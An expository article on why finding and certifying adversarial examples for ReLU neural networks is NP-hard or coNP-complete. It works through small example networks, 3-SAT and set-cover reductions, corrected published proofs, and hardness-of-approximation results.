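# NP-hardness of finding adversarial examples for ReLU networks, and defenses built on it

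## ReLU networks, adversarial examples and what NP-hard means

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that differs only slightly from an ordinary input but that a classifier puts in a different class. Defenses against such inputs often fail, and *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) lists several that were defeated by small changes to existing attacks. In 2017 Katz and colleagues published a proof that checking properties of ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network, is NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly in every case. Finding adversarial examples is just as hard, and some later defenses try to use that difficulty to stop attackers. Whether they can depends on exactly what has been proved, which takes some definitions from machine learning and complexity theory to explain.

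### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple function, called the activation, to the results. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) allows two activations in a ReLU network: ReLU(x) = max(0, x), and the identity, which leaves its input unchanged and usually appears in the last layer.

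Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The output is the score s = h₁ + h₂ − 2, and the network classifies the input as "yes" if s is at least 0 and "no" otherwise. With many classes there is usually one output per class, and the network picks the class with the largest output. For the input (2, 1) the neurons give 3 and 1, so the score is 2 and the class is "yes". For (0, 1) they give 1 and 0, so the score is −1 and the class is "no".

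A neuron is active when its sum is at least 0, and ReLU then passes the sum on unchanged. Otherwise the neuron is inactive, and ReLU replaces the sum with 0. Two neurons allow four combinations of active and inactive, each with its own region of the plane and its own formula for the score.

| Active neurons | Region | Score |
|---|---|---|
| both | x₁ at least as large as x₂ and −x₂ | 2x₁ − 2 |
| only h₁ | above both diagonals | x₁ + x₂ − 2 |
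| only h₂ | below both diagonals | x₁ − x₂ − 2 |
| neither | left of both diagonals | −2 |

Every formula in the last column is linear, and neighboring formulas agree where their regions meet, so the score has kinks but no jumps. The same holds for any ReLU network. Once we know which neurons are active, the network computes only weighted sums of weighted sums, which are themselves weighted sums. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons.

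Even a small network can be hard to understand because of its weights. Bollig gives two networks with the same layout of three ReLU neurons. The first has weights of 0, 1 and −1 and computes the larger of its two inputs, which a line of algebra confirms. The second has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2) and 92.79 for (4, 93), but what it computes in general is not obvious. Training produces weights like those in the second network, often millions of them.

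### Norms, radius and boundary distance

The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates. The L2 norm is straight-line distance. The L∞ norm counts only the largest change to any single coordinate. If an attacker adds 0.5 to both inputs of the little network, the change measures 1 in L1, about 0.71 in L2 and 0.5 in L∞. For an image, the choice of norm matters because a limit in L∞ lets the attacker alter every pixel a little, while a limit in L1 lets the attacker concentrate the whole change in a few pixels.

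Marro and Lombardi define an adversarial example for an input x as an input within distance ε of x that the classifier puts in a different class from x. The radius ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The definition uses the classifier's own answer for x, not the true class, so a classifier that answers "no" to everything has no adversarial examples. Robustness in this sense is therefore useful only if the classifier is also accurate.

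The boundary distance of x is the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. *When to Trust AI* (2023) calls this the maximal safe radius. The input (0, 1) has a score of −1, so the attacker has to raise the score by 1. Around that point the score is x₁ + x₂ − 2, so x₁ + x₂ must grow by 1. The smallest change in L∞ that achieves this is adding 0.5 to each coordinate, which gives (0.5, 1.5), where the score is 0 and the answer flips. The boundary distance of (0, 1) is therefore 0.5 in L∞, about 0.71 in L2 and 1 in L1.

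### Existence, nearest example, proof of absence

People who write about attacks often confuse three questions: whether an adversarial example exists within the radius, which one is nearest, and whether anyone can prove that there is none.

In L∞, the input (0, 1) has an adversarial example at radius 0.5 but none at radius 0.4. A proof that none exists is called a certificate, and the one for radius 0.4 is as follows. If each coordinate moves by at most 0.4, then x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.8 and x₁ − x₂ is at most −0.2. So h₁ is at most 1.8 and h₂ is 0, which means the score is at most −0.2 and the answer stays "no" throughout the square.

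An exact attack is an algorithm that finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, or finds the nearest one. A heuristic attack is a fast search without that guarantee, and it usually follows the gradient (the direction in which the score changes fastest). Suppose a heuristic attack moves (0, 1) to (1, 1). The score there is 0, so the adversarial example is genuine, but it lies at L∞ distance 1, twice the boundary distance. A successful heuristic attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the boundary distance. More importantly, *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) notes that a failed attack at some radius does not show that the network is safe at that radius.

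At the input (−1, 0), for example, neither neuron is active and the score is −2 everywhere nearby, so the gradient is zero and a plain gradient search stays where it started. Yet (0.5, 1.5), at L∞ distance 1.5, gets the answer "yes".

Quick methods of proof can fail on the same input. At radius 1.4 there is no adversarial example for (−1, 0), but the kind of estimate used above cannot prove it. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can reach 1.8 somewhere in the square, so the estimate allows a score as high as 1.8 + 1.8 − 2 = 1.6, which is too high to rule out an adversarial example. The estimate ignores the fact that the two neurons never reach 1.8 at the same input. Checking the four rows of the table does prove it, because within the square the four formulas reach at most −1.2, −0.2, −0.2 and −2. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026)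 describes the same choice for verification software. A complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time, but it may need exponentially many steps, while an incomplete one runs in polynomial time but sometimes cannot decide.

### P, NP and reductions

Complexity theory deals mainly with decision problems, which are infinite families of yes-or-no questions, each called an instance. An algorithm's running time is the number of steps it takes as a function of the instance's length. By convention, the running time for a given length is the maximum over all instances of that length (*Computational Complexity Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

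P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Theorists roughly equate polynomial time with feasibility. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside P is 3-SAT. An instance is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables by "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, gives an instance with four clauses, here with the variables renamed:

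(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (a or not b or d) and (not a or not c or not d)

Setting a and b to true and c and d to false satisfies all four. Four variables allow only 16 assignments, so it is easy to try them all. With 100 variables, a computer that tested a billion assignments per second would need about 40 trillion years. Practical solvers are much faster than this on many formulas, but nobody has found an algorithm that is fast on all of them.

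Checking a proposed assignment, on the other hand, takes one pass through the formula. NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence, called a witness, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Complexity theorists also call a witness a certificate, but in robustness research a certificate instead proves that no adversarial example exists. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are equal.

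A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Anyone with a fast algorithm for B can then solve A quickly by translating each instance and solving the result. B is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Cook proved in 1971 that 3-SAT is NP-complete, so to show that a new problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce 3-SAT to it. For adversarial examples, this means translating 3-SAT formulas into networks. Translating attacks into formulas would show only that a good 3-SAT solver can attack networks.

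The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short witnesses. One example is "Is this formula unsatisfiable?", where a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. One way to prove a "yes" answer is to rule out every assignment. Eight clauses can be formed using all three variables a, b and c, depending on which are negated. Each clause excludes one of the eight possible assignments, so no assignment satisfies all eight clauses. For large unsatisfiable formulas, nobody knows a general kind of evidence that stays short. Most theorists believe that none exists, which would mean that NP and coNP differ.

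### Where the questions about adversarial examples fall

Deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius of an input x is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi prove this for ReLU classifiers in L∞ and extend it to the other norms and to attacks that aim for one particular wrong class. The problem is in NP because the adversarial example itself serves as the witness. To verify it, one measures its distance from x, runs the network on it once, and compares the answer with the one for x.

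That argument needs a short witness, but a real number can have infinitely many digits. Marro and Lombardi assume inputs with a fixed number of bits, as in image files. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found that the proof by Katz and colleagues had not addressed this problem, and they used the list of active neurons as the witness instead. With the list fixed, the network is linear and the question becomes a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. Trying every list takes at most four linear programs for the two-neuron network but could take 2¹⁰⁰ for a network with 100 neurons, and no known method avoids that kind of growth on every network.

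Finding the nearest adversarial example is NP-hard, but it is not NP-complete because its answer is a point rather than a yes or no. It is at least as hard as deciding whether an adversarial example exists within distance ε, since comparing the boundary distance with ε answers that question. It is not much harder, because an algorithm that decides existence can approximate the boundary distance by repeatedly halving the range of possible radii. Thirty rounds narrow the range by a factor of about a billion.

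Deciding that an input has no adversarial example is coNP-complete. An algorithm that always decides existence correctly also decides absence, so the two problems take the same computing time. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it. A certificate that none exists can also be short, as it was for (0, 1), but if NP and coNP differ, some robust inputs have no short certificate in any proof system that a computer can check quickly. The hardness also covers the cases that engineers meet. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, point out that the inputs within an L∞ radius form a box, and that asking whether some input in a box gets a wrong answer is exactly the query in the standard format for complete verifiers. Choosing weights that make a network robust appears to be harder still; Marro and Lombardi place it in Σ₂ᴾ, a class that theorists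 believe extends well beyond NP.

### What a defender might hope for

Using a classifier takes one pass through the network, while an exact attack on it may take exponential time. If attackers cannot avoid spending that much time, the defender might be safe.

If P and NP differ, NP-hardness means that an exact attack needs more than polynomial time on some networks, but not necessarily exponential time. To get exponential lower bounds, theorists used to also assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above 0. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) uses this hypothesis for one of its lower bounds. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist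 Lance Fortnow, gives the new running time, in which the exponent grows like n·log log n/√(log n) instead of n. Fortnow adds that the algorithm does not carry over to NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables.

Attackers gain nothing from this in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. But a defender can no longer cite the hypothesis to argue that exact attacks must take exponential time.

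P versus NP is open as of December 2026. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow bets that the classes differ and does not expect to live to see a proof, by a person or a machine. NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case. Cook notes that even if P and NP differ, fast algorithms might still solve most instances. Ruling that out would require average-case hardness, which none of these theorems establishes.

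## Proving that an exact attack can solve any 3-SAT formula

To prove that attacking ReLU networks is NP-hard, one needs a method that turns any 3-SAT formula into a network and an input, such that the input has an adversarial example exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) published the basis of such a method in *Reluplex*, but it contains an error that makes the answer "yes" for every formula, even unsatisfiable ones. Sälzer and Lange corrected the error. In their version, a formula with four variables and three clauses becomes a network with 11 ReLUs, which is small enough to check by hand.

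Both articles are about reachability, a slightly more general problem than attacks. An instance consists of a ReLU network, a list of linear inequalities for the input and a second list for the output. The question is whether some input satisfies the first list while the network's output satisfies the second. An L∞ attack on a two-class network is the case where the first list keeps each input coordinate within ε of its original value and the second requires the score to be on the other side of the threshold.

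### Membership in NP

Katz and colleagues use the network's input as the witness but give no bound on its length, so just reading it could take exponential time.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, instead guess the list of active neurons, one bit per ReLU. Let z be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU and h the value that leaves it. The bit replaces the equation h = max(0, z), which is not linear, by conditions that are:

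- If the bit is 1, then z ≥ 0 and h = z.
- If the bit is 0, then z ≤ 0 and h = 0.

Together with the two original lists, these conditions form a linear program about as long as the instance. Any solution contains an input that satisfies the reachability conditions, because every h in the solution equals max(0, z). Conversely, if such an input exists, running the network on it gives the bits to guess. The bits are therefore a short witness that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

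Take the two-neuron network from the previous section, with score h₁ + h₂ − 2, the input (0, 1) and an L∞ radius of 0.5. Guess that h₁ is active and h₂ is not. The linear program is then:

−0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.5 and 0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1.5
x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0
x₁ + x₂ − 2 ≥ 0

Its only solution is (0.5, 1.5), the nearest adversarial example. At radius 0.4 the last line cannot hold, and this guess leads nowhere.

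The repair also justifies the original witness. By a standard theorem, a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one of polynomial length. Sälzer and Lange conclude that whenever a suitable input exists, a short one does too. So Katz and colleagues were right that one can guess the input, but they left out the reason, both in their proof and in the extended version they published later.

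Attacks on classifiers raise two more issues. A network with a threshold at 0 outputs "no" when the score is strictly below 0, whereas linear programs normally use "at most" and "at least". With many classes, the attacker also has to specify which class overtakes the original one. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, handles both issues. Linear programs can still be solved in polynomial time when some inequalities are strict, and the witness can include the index of the winning class. Wurm's argument covers L1 and L∞, where linear inequalities describe all the points within a given radius. It fails for L2 because those points form a round ball, so the system is no longer linear.

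The ideas needed for this in 2017 had been available since 1985, when Sontag classified the complexity of statements about real numbers that use only addition, comparison and logical connectives. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, observes that a ReLU network is such a statement, and that guessing the active neurons and then solving a linear program is therefore the simplest case of Sontag's theorem.

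### Gadgets for "not", "or" and "and"

The hardness proof needs a formula to translate. Sälzer and Lange use this one:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

Each variable becomes one input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Katz and colleagues build the rest from gadgets, small pieces of network that each compute one logical operation:

not(x) = 1 − x
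or(p, q, r) = 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r)

If p, q and r are all 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the "or" gadget gives 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the gadget gives 1. For "and", the network adds up the values of all m clauses, and the output condition requires a total of exactly m. Without the ReLU, a clause with two true literals (variables or negated variables) would count double and could make up for a clause with none.

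With X₁ and X₂ true and the other two variables false, all three clauses give 1 and the total is 3. With X₀ and X₂ true instead, the second clause gives 0 and the total is 2. As long as every input is 0 or 1, the network's total is the number of satisfied clauses, so it equals m only for a satisfying assignment.

But a network accepts any real number as input, and linear inequalities cannot restrict an input to 0 and 1, because if both values satisfy the inequalities, so does every value between them. Fractional inputs break the construction. If every input is ½, each literal is also ½, negated or not, so each clause adds up to 1.5 and its "or" gadget outputs 1. The total is then m for any formula, satisfiable or not.

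### The faulty gadget and its repair

Katz and colleagues saw this difficulty and added one more gadget per input to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. For a very small number ε (here just a tolerance, not the attacker's radius), it computes

g(x) = max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

and the output condition requires g(x) to lie between 0 and ε. They call it straightforward to show that, for x between 0 and 1, this happens only if x is within ε of 0 or of 1.

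Sälzer and Lange try x = 2ε. Both terms are then 0, so g(x) = 0, which the condition allows, although 2ε is too far from 0 and nowhere near 1. The gadget outputs ε at x = 0 and x = 1 and less in between, so a condition that only sets an upper limit on its value accepts every x from 0 to 1. The input with every coordinate at ½ therefore passes, and its clause total is still m, so the answer is "yes" even for the unsatisfiable formula from the previous section, made of all eight clauses on three variables.

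The extended version of *Reluplex* repairs the gadget by also requiring g(x) to be at least ε/2, which an input in the middle fails. Sälzer and Lange replace it by

bool(x) = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

and require the result to be 0. The first two terms add up to the distance between x and ½, so bool(x) is 0 exactly when that distance is ½, which means that x is 0 or 1. There is no tolerance left to reason about, and the reduction is correct. Bollig teaches the proof in this form, with the same formula.

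These networks still pass some values through hidden layers unchanged, which practical ReLU networks do not do. Sälzer and Lange remove this difference by replacing each neuron that passes a value unchanged with two ReLUs, since z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z).

### The formula as a network with 11 ReLUs

Sälzer and Lange then compress the construction into a single hidden layer with one output. Each input xᵢ gets two ReLUs, max(0, ½ − xᵢ) and max(0, xᵢ − ½), which together give its distance from ½. Each clause gets one ReLU, which computes 1 minus the sum of the clause's literals, with 1 − xᵢ standing for a negated variable. For the formula above, the clause neurons simplify to:

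c₁ = max(0, 1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂)
c₂ = max(0, x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1)
c₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

A clause neuron works as an alarm: on inputs of 0 and 1 it outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network adds the distances and subtracts the alarms:

y = |x₀ − ½| + |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| + |x₃ − ½| − c₁ − c₂ − c₃

A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with 2n + m ReLUs, which is 8 + 3 = 11 here. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs 600 ReLUs, a tiny network by machine learning standards, and the network can be written down in one pass through the formula. The reachability question is whether some input with all coordinates between 0 and 1 gives y = n/2. The hardness does not depend on this particular network shape, since Bournez and colleagues also prove it for deep networks only four neurons wide.

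### From reachability to an attack

Sälzer and Lange's article covers reachability but not the short step from their network to an attack. For this step, we have the network put an input in class B if y is at least n/2, which is 2 here, and in class A otherwise. The attacker starts from the center (½, ½, ½, ½) with an L∞ radius of ½, and can therefore reach exactly the inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. These inputs form a four-dimensional cube whose 16 corners are the 16 assignments.

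| Input | Sum of distances from ½ | c₁, c₂, c₃ | y | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | B |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | A |
| (0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | 1.6 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.6 | A |

The center is in class A, so an adversarial example is any point of the cube in class B. The corner (0, 1, 1, 0) is an adversarial example that encodes a satisfying assignment. The corner (1, 0, 1, 0) violates the second clause, which lowers its score by 1. The last input has no clause penalty, but its score is below the threshold because its coordinates are not exactly 0 or 1.

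For any formula, the center lies in class A. Each clause neuron there receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and outputs 0, and all the distances are 0, so y = 0. It remains to show that the cube contains a point of class B exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Suppose first that some assignment satisfies the formula. At the corresponding corner, every coordinate is ½ from the center, so the distances add up to n/2. Every clause has a true literal, so every clause neuron outputs 0. Therefore y = n/2, and the corner is an adversarial example.

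Suppose the cube contains an adversarial example, meaning a point where the output y is at least n/2. Each coordinate is at most ½ away from ½, so the distances add up to at most n/2, and the clause neurons can only lower the total. The output can reach n/2 only if every coordinate is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause neuron outputs 0. Each clause then has at least one true literal, so reading the coordinates as truth values gives a satisfying assignment.

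Anyone with a fast exact attack could thus solve any 3-SAT formula quickly by building the network, attacking the center and checking whether the attack succeeds. If it does, the adversarial example encodes a satisfying assignment.

If each clause uses three different variables, the proof doesn't depend on hitting the threshold exactly, which no computer with rounding errors can guarantee. Suppose we round each coordinate of an input in the cube to the nearer of 0 and 1, and the resulting corner violates some clause. If rounding moves that clause's three inputs by a total of t, the distances add up to at most n/2 − t and the clause's neuron outputs at least 1 − t, so y is at most n/2 − 1. When the formula is unsatisfiable, every corner violates some clause, so this bound holds for every input in the cube. The highest possible y is therefore n/2 for satisfiable formulas and at most n/2 − 1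 for unsatisfiable ones, and any threshold between these values works. With a threshold of 1.5, the last input in the table would count as an adversarial example, and rounding it would give a satisfying assignment.

Wurm built another network with a gap of 1, which has two hidden layers and would need 23 neurons for this formula. It outputs 0 at the center, and its output for any input is at most the number of clauses that the rounded input satisfies. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) gives a similar reduction with a gap that grows with the number of clauses.

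The 11-ReLU network is easy to attack. Each clause rules out two of the 16 corners, and no corner violates two clauses, so 10 corners satisfy the formula. An attacker who picks corners at random succeeds with probability 5/8 on each try and fails five times in a row less than 1% of the time. No single network can be hard in the sense of complexity theory, since a program could store the answer. NP-hardness applies to the whole infinite family of networks, and some of them are much harder to attack by guessing. If a formula has 100 variables and one satisfying assignment, a random corner satisfies it with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

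The formula doesn't affect the direction of a gradient search from the center until the search moves further out. While every coordinate stays within 1/6 of ½, the literals of each clause add up to at least 1, so all the clause neurons output 0 and y is just the sum of the distances. In this region, two formulas with the same number of variables give identical scores, and the scores give no reason to prefer one corner over another.

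### Marro and Lombardi's theorem about attacks

Marro and Lombardi prove directly, without a detour through reachability, that L∞ attacks on ReLU classifiers are NP-complete. This is their Theorem 3.1.

The theorem assumes that inputs have a fixed length, which lets the adversarial example itself serve as the witness, and that any two different inputs are at least some fixed distance μ apart. Numbers in 32-bit floating-point format meet both conditions, but the set of all fractions between 0 and 1 meets neither.

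For hardness they also start from the center of the cube with radius ½, but they encode assignments differently. A coordinate above ½ means true and any other value means false, so every point of the cube stands for an assignment, not just the corners. This calls for a function that jumps from 0 to 1, and the output of a ReLU network never jumps. Fixed precision gets around the problem:

step(x) = (max(0, x) − max(0, x − μ)) / μ

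This function is 0 up to x = 0, rises steeply to 1 at x = μ, and stays at 1 after that. No input lies between 0 and μ, so the output is always 0 or 1. If inputs have three decimal places, μ is 0.001 and the slope is 1,000.

Marro and Lombardi use such steps to build "and" and "or", then combine those into a network that evaluates the whole formula. They also add a test that recognizes the center and always puts it in class 0. The center stands for the assignment in which every variable is false. Without the test, if that assignment satisfied the formula, the center would be in class 1, and the attack would look for an assignment that doesn't satisfy the formula.

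The printed proof has a small error in its "or" function, which returns 1 even when both inputs are 0. Applying the step function above to the sum of the two inputs corrects this, so the theorem still holds.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) had already treated a coordinate as true when it exceeds ½ in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, where they showed that evading an ensemble of decision trees is NP-complete. A decision tree can test directly whether x₀ exceeds 0.5, so the proof needs no trick with precision. Each clause becomes a small tree in which the one path that makes the clause false ends in −m, and all other paths end in 1. The classifier adds up the trees' outputs. For the three-clause formula, a satisfying assignment scores 3, and any other assignment scores at most −3 + 1 + 1 = −1. They caution that ensembles produced by common training methods may still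 be easy to evade. Marro and Lombardi likewise state that they chose their networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise in natural settings.

The first of several corollaries extends Theorem 3.1 to other norms, including L1 and L2. In L2, the corners of the four-dimensional cube are at distance 1 from the center, outside a ball of radius ½. But the assignment depends only on whether each coordinate is above or below ½, so the attacker can replace (0, 1, 1, 0) with (¼, ¾, ¾, ¼), which is exactly ½ from the center. In L1, (⅜, ⅝, ⅝, ⅜) represents the same assignment and is also at distance ½.

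The 11-ReLU network cannot use these points, because its output increases with distance from ½. It does work for L2 with radius 1, because the four coordinate distances from the center then add up to at most 2, and reach 2 only at the corners. Wurm's more general method does not assume fixed precision. It adds layers in front of the network that leave points in the L1 ball unchanged and move all other points of the L2 ball into it, so the enlarged network is exactly as hard to attack in L2 as the original was in L1.

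The second corollary extends the result to targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong class. The network in the proof has only two classes, so the only wrong class an attacker can target is class 1. The third corollary shows that the problem is still NP-complete if ReLU networks are replaced by arbitrary classifiers that run in polynomial time. It is in NP because checking an adversarial example still takes one run of the classifier, and it is NP-hard because these classifiers include the ReLU networks from the proof.

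Before Marro and Lombardi's article, an appendix to *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proved that it is NP-hard to find the input change that maximizes a ReLU network's loss (the error measure used in training) when each coordinate may move within a fixed interval. The appendix credits the result essentially to Katz and colleagues.

The 11-ReLU construction also shows why certification is coNP-complete. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the center of the cube has no adversarial example at radius ½, and a certificate of this proves that no assignment satisfies the formula. A verifier that could quickly certify every robust input could therefore quickly refute every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula.

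## Checking whether approximation or random noise removes the hardness

The proofs so far show that exact attacks on specially built networks are NP-hard. In the worst case, neither approximation nor random noise makes the problem easy. An approximate attack is often good enough, since a change twice as large as necessary may still be too small for a person to notice. Noise is worth checking because the weights in those networks have unusually simple values, such as ½ and 1, and slightly perturbing them might have removed the hard cases.

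### Approximating the boundary distance

In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues studied how well an algorithm can approximate the boundary distance in L1. An algorithm has approximation ratio α if, for every network and input, it returns a number that is at most the boundary distance and at least 1/α times that distance. They proved in Theorem 3.1 that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a ratio better than (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons. Here ln is the natural logarithm, and o(1) is a term that shrinks to 0 as n grows.

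The definition describes a certified radius, but the theorem also applies to attacks. If a fast attack always found an adversarial example within α times the boundary distance, dividing the distance to that example by α would give a certified radius with ratio α.

The proof is a reduction from set cover. Given a collection of sets, the task is to choose as few as possible so that every element is in at least one chosen set. Earlier work had shown that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the minimum number of sets within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of elements.

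The sets P = {1, 2, 3} and Q = {4, 5, 6} together cover the elements 1 to 6. If R = {1, 2, 4, 5} is also available, a greedy rule that always takes the set with the most uncovered elements starts with R, then needs both P and Q, and so uses three sets.

The network has one input per set, and the attack starts with all inputs at 0. With d sets and δ = 1/d, the network applies this function to each input u:

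t(u) = max(0, u − 1 + δ) − max(0, δ − u)

The function t(u) is negative for u below δ, 0 between δ and 1 − δ, and positive above 1 − δ. In the example δ is 1/3, so the attacker chooses a set by raising its u above 2/3, which makes t(u) positive. For each element, the network takes the largest t among the sets that contain it. The score is the smallest of these values, and the network answers "yes" if the score is positive. The attacker gets a "yes" exactly when the chosen sets cover every element.

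Raising the inputs for P and Q to 0.67 produces an adversarial example at an L1 distance of 1.34. In general, if the smallest cover has k sets, the distance to the decision boundary is k(1 − 1/d), which is 4/3 here. Approximating this distance is therefore as hard as approximating k. The greedy cover also gives an adversarial example, but at distance 2.01, about 1.5 times the boundary distance.

For n = 10,000, ln n is about 9.2, so if the o(1) term were negligible, a fast algorithm might certify a radius of only 0.11 for an input whose boundary distance is 1. But the bound is asymptotic, and the theorem doesn't establish how large n must be for that term to be negligible, so it proves nothing about networks with exactly 10,000 neurons. Also, n in the proof is the number of elements in the set-cover instance, and the network needs further ReLUs to compute the maxima and minima. If it has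 N ReLUs and N is at most n^c for some constant c, the bound is at least about (ln N)/c, which still grows with the network but may be well below ln N.

The result also depends on the norm. In L1, each chosen set adds separately to the size of the perturbation. In L∞, raising all the inputs by the same amount gives a perturbation no larger than raising one, so the boundary distance is 1 − 1/d for every collection of d sets and does not depend on k, the size of the smallest cover. In L2, the distance is √k(1 − 1/d), and the same proof only rules out approximation ratios below roughly √(ln n), which is about 3 for n = 10,000.

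The theorem rules out a guarantee for all networks, but fast methods can still do well on particular ones. Weng and colleagues also present two fast algorithms for computing certified radii. On small networks, the algorithms came within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact boundary distance and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

### Approximating the highest score

An attacker can also fix the radius and try to find the maximum score within it. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2025) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate a ReLU network's maximum output within a constant factor unless P = NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) states the result for any multiplicative factor, even for networks with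 one hidden layer.

The reason is that it is hard to tell even whether the maximum is positive. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove this using an NP-complete graph problem. Each edge has an integer weight, which may be negative, and the question is whether the nodes can be split into two groups so that the weights of the edges between the groups add up to more than 0. The network has one input per node, and each edge contributes to the output its weight times the absolute difference between the inputs at its two ends, which takes two ReLUs.

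A graph with three nodes might give the score

s = 2|a − b| − |b − c| − 2|a − c|

Separating b from the other two nodes cuts the edges with weights 2 and −1, for a total of 1. The matching input, b = 1 and a = c = 0, also has a score of 1. If the weight −1 becomes −2, no split has a positive total, and no input has a positive score, because |a − b| is at most |b − c| + |a − c|.

For larger graphs, each threshold within the range of the input values splits the nodes into those above it and those below it. The score is the sum of the totals for these splits, each multiplied by the length of the interval of thresholds that produces it. If the score is positive, at least one split must have a positive total.

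Over inputs between 0 and 1, the highest score is therefore 0 if no split has a positive total and at least 1 otherwise. An algorithm guaranteed to reach even a millionth of the maximum score would return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would solve the graph problem.

But a multiplicative factor is a questionable way to measure error in scores. Adding 100 to both the score and the threshold doesn't change the attacker's problem. In the three-node example, though, it changes the two possible maxima to 100 and 101, so an algorithm that always returns 100 is within 1% of both.

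The same networks give a result about distance, which does not have this problem. Suppose the threshold is 1, every input starts at 0, and an extra input z adds max(0, z − 1,000,000) to the score. If some split has a positive total, there is an adversarial example at L∞ distance 1 or less. Otherwise only z can bring the score up to 1, and the nearest adversarial example is at distance 1,000,001. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the L∞ boundary distance within a factor of a million, and replacing the million with a larger constant rules out a larger factor. This is far beyond ln n, but the result relies on a network designed to have no adversarial examples at intermediate distances.

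Limiting the absolute error in the score also avoids the problem with factors. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that approximating a network's lowest output to within a certain constant is still NP-hard, even with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer. The constant comes from Max-3SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. A gap in the score also helps answer the question about noise, because noise in the weights changes the attacker's problem only if it moves the score across the threshold.

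### Smoothed analysis

Noise does remove worst-case hardness for the simplex method, a popular algorithm for linear programs that is fast in practice but takes exponential time on some instances. Researchers already knew that it is fast on average for completely random linear programs. Spielman recalls in SciLogs' *What is smoothed analysis?* that people did not find this a convincing explanation of its speed in practice, because random inputs are very special.

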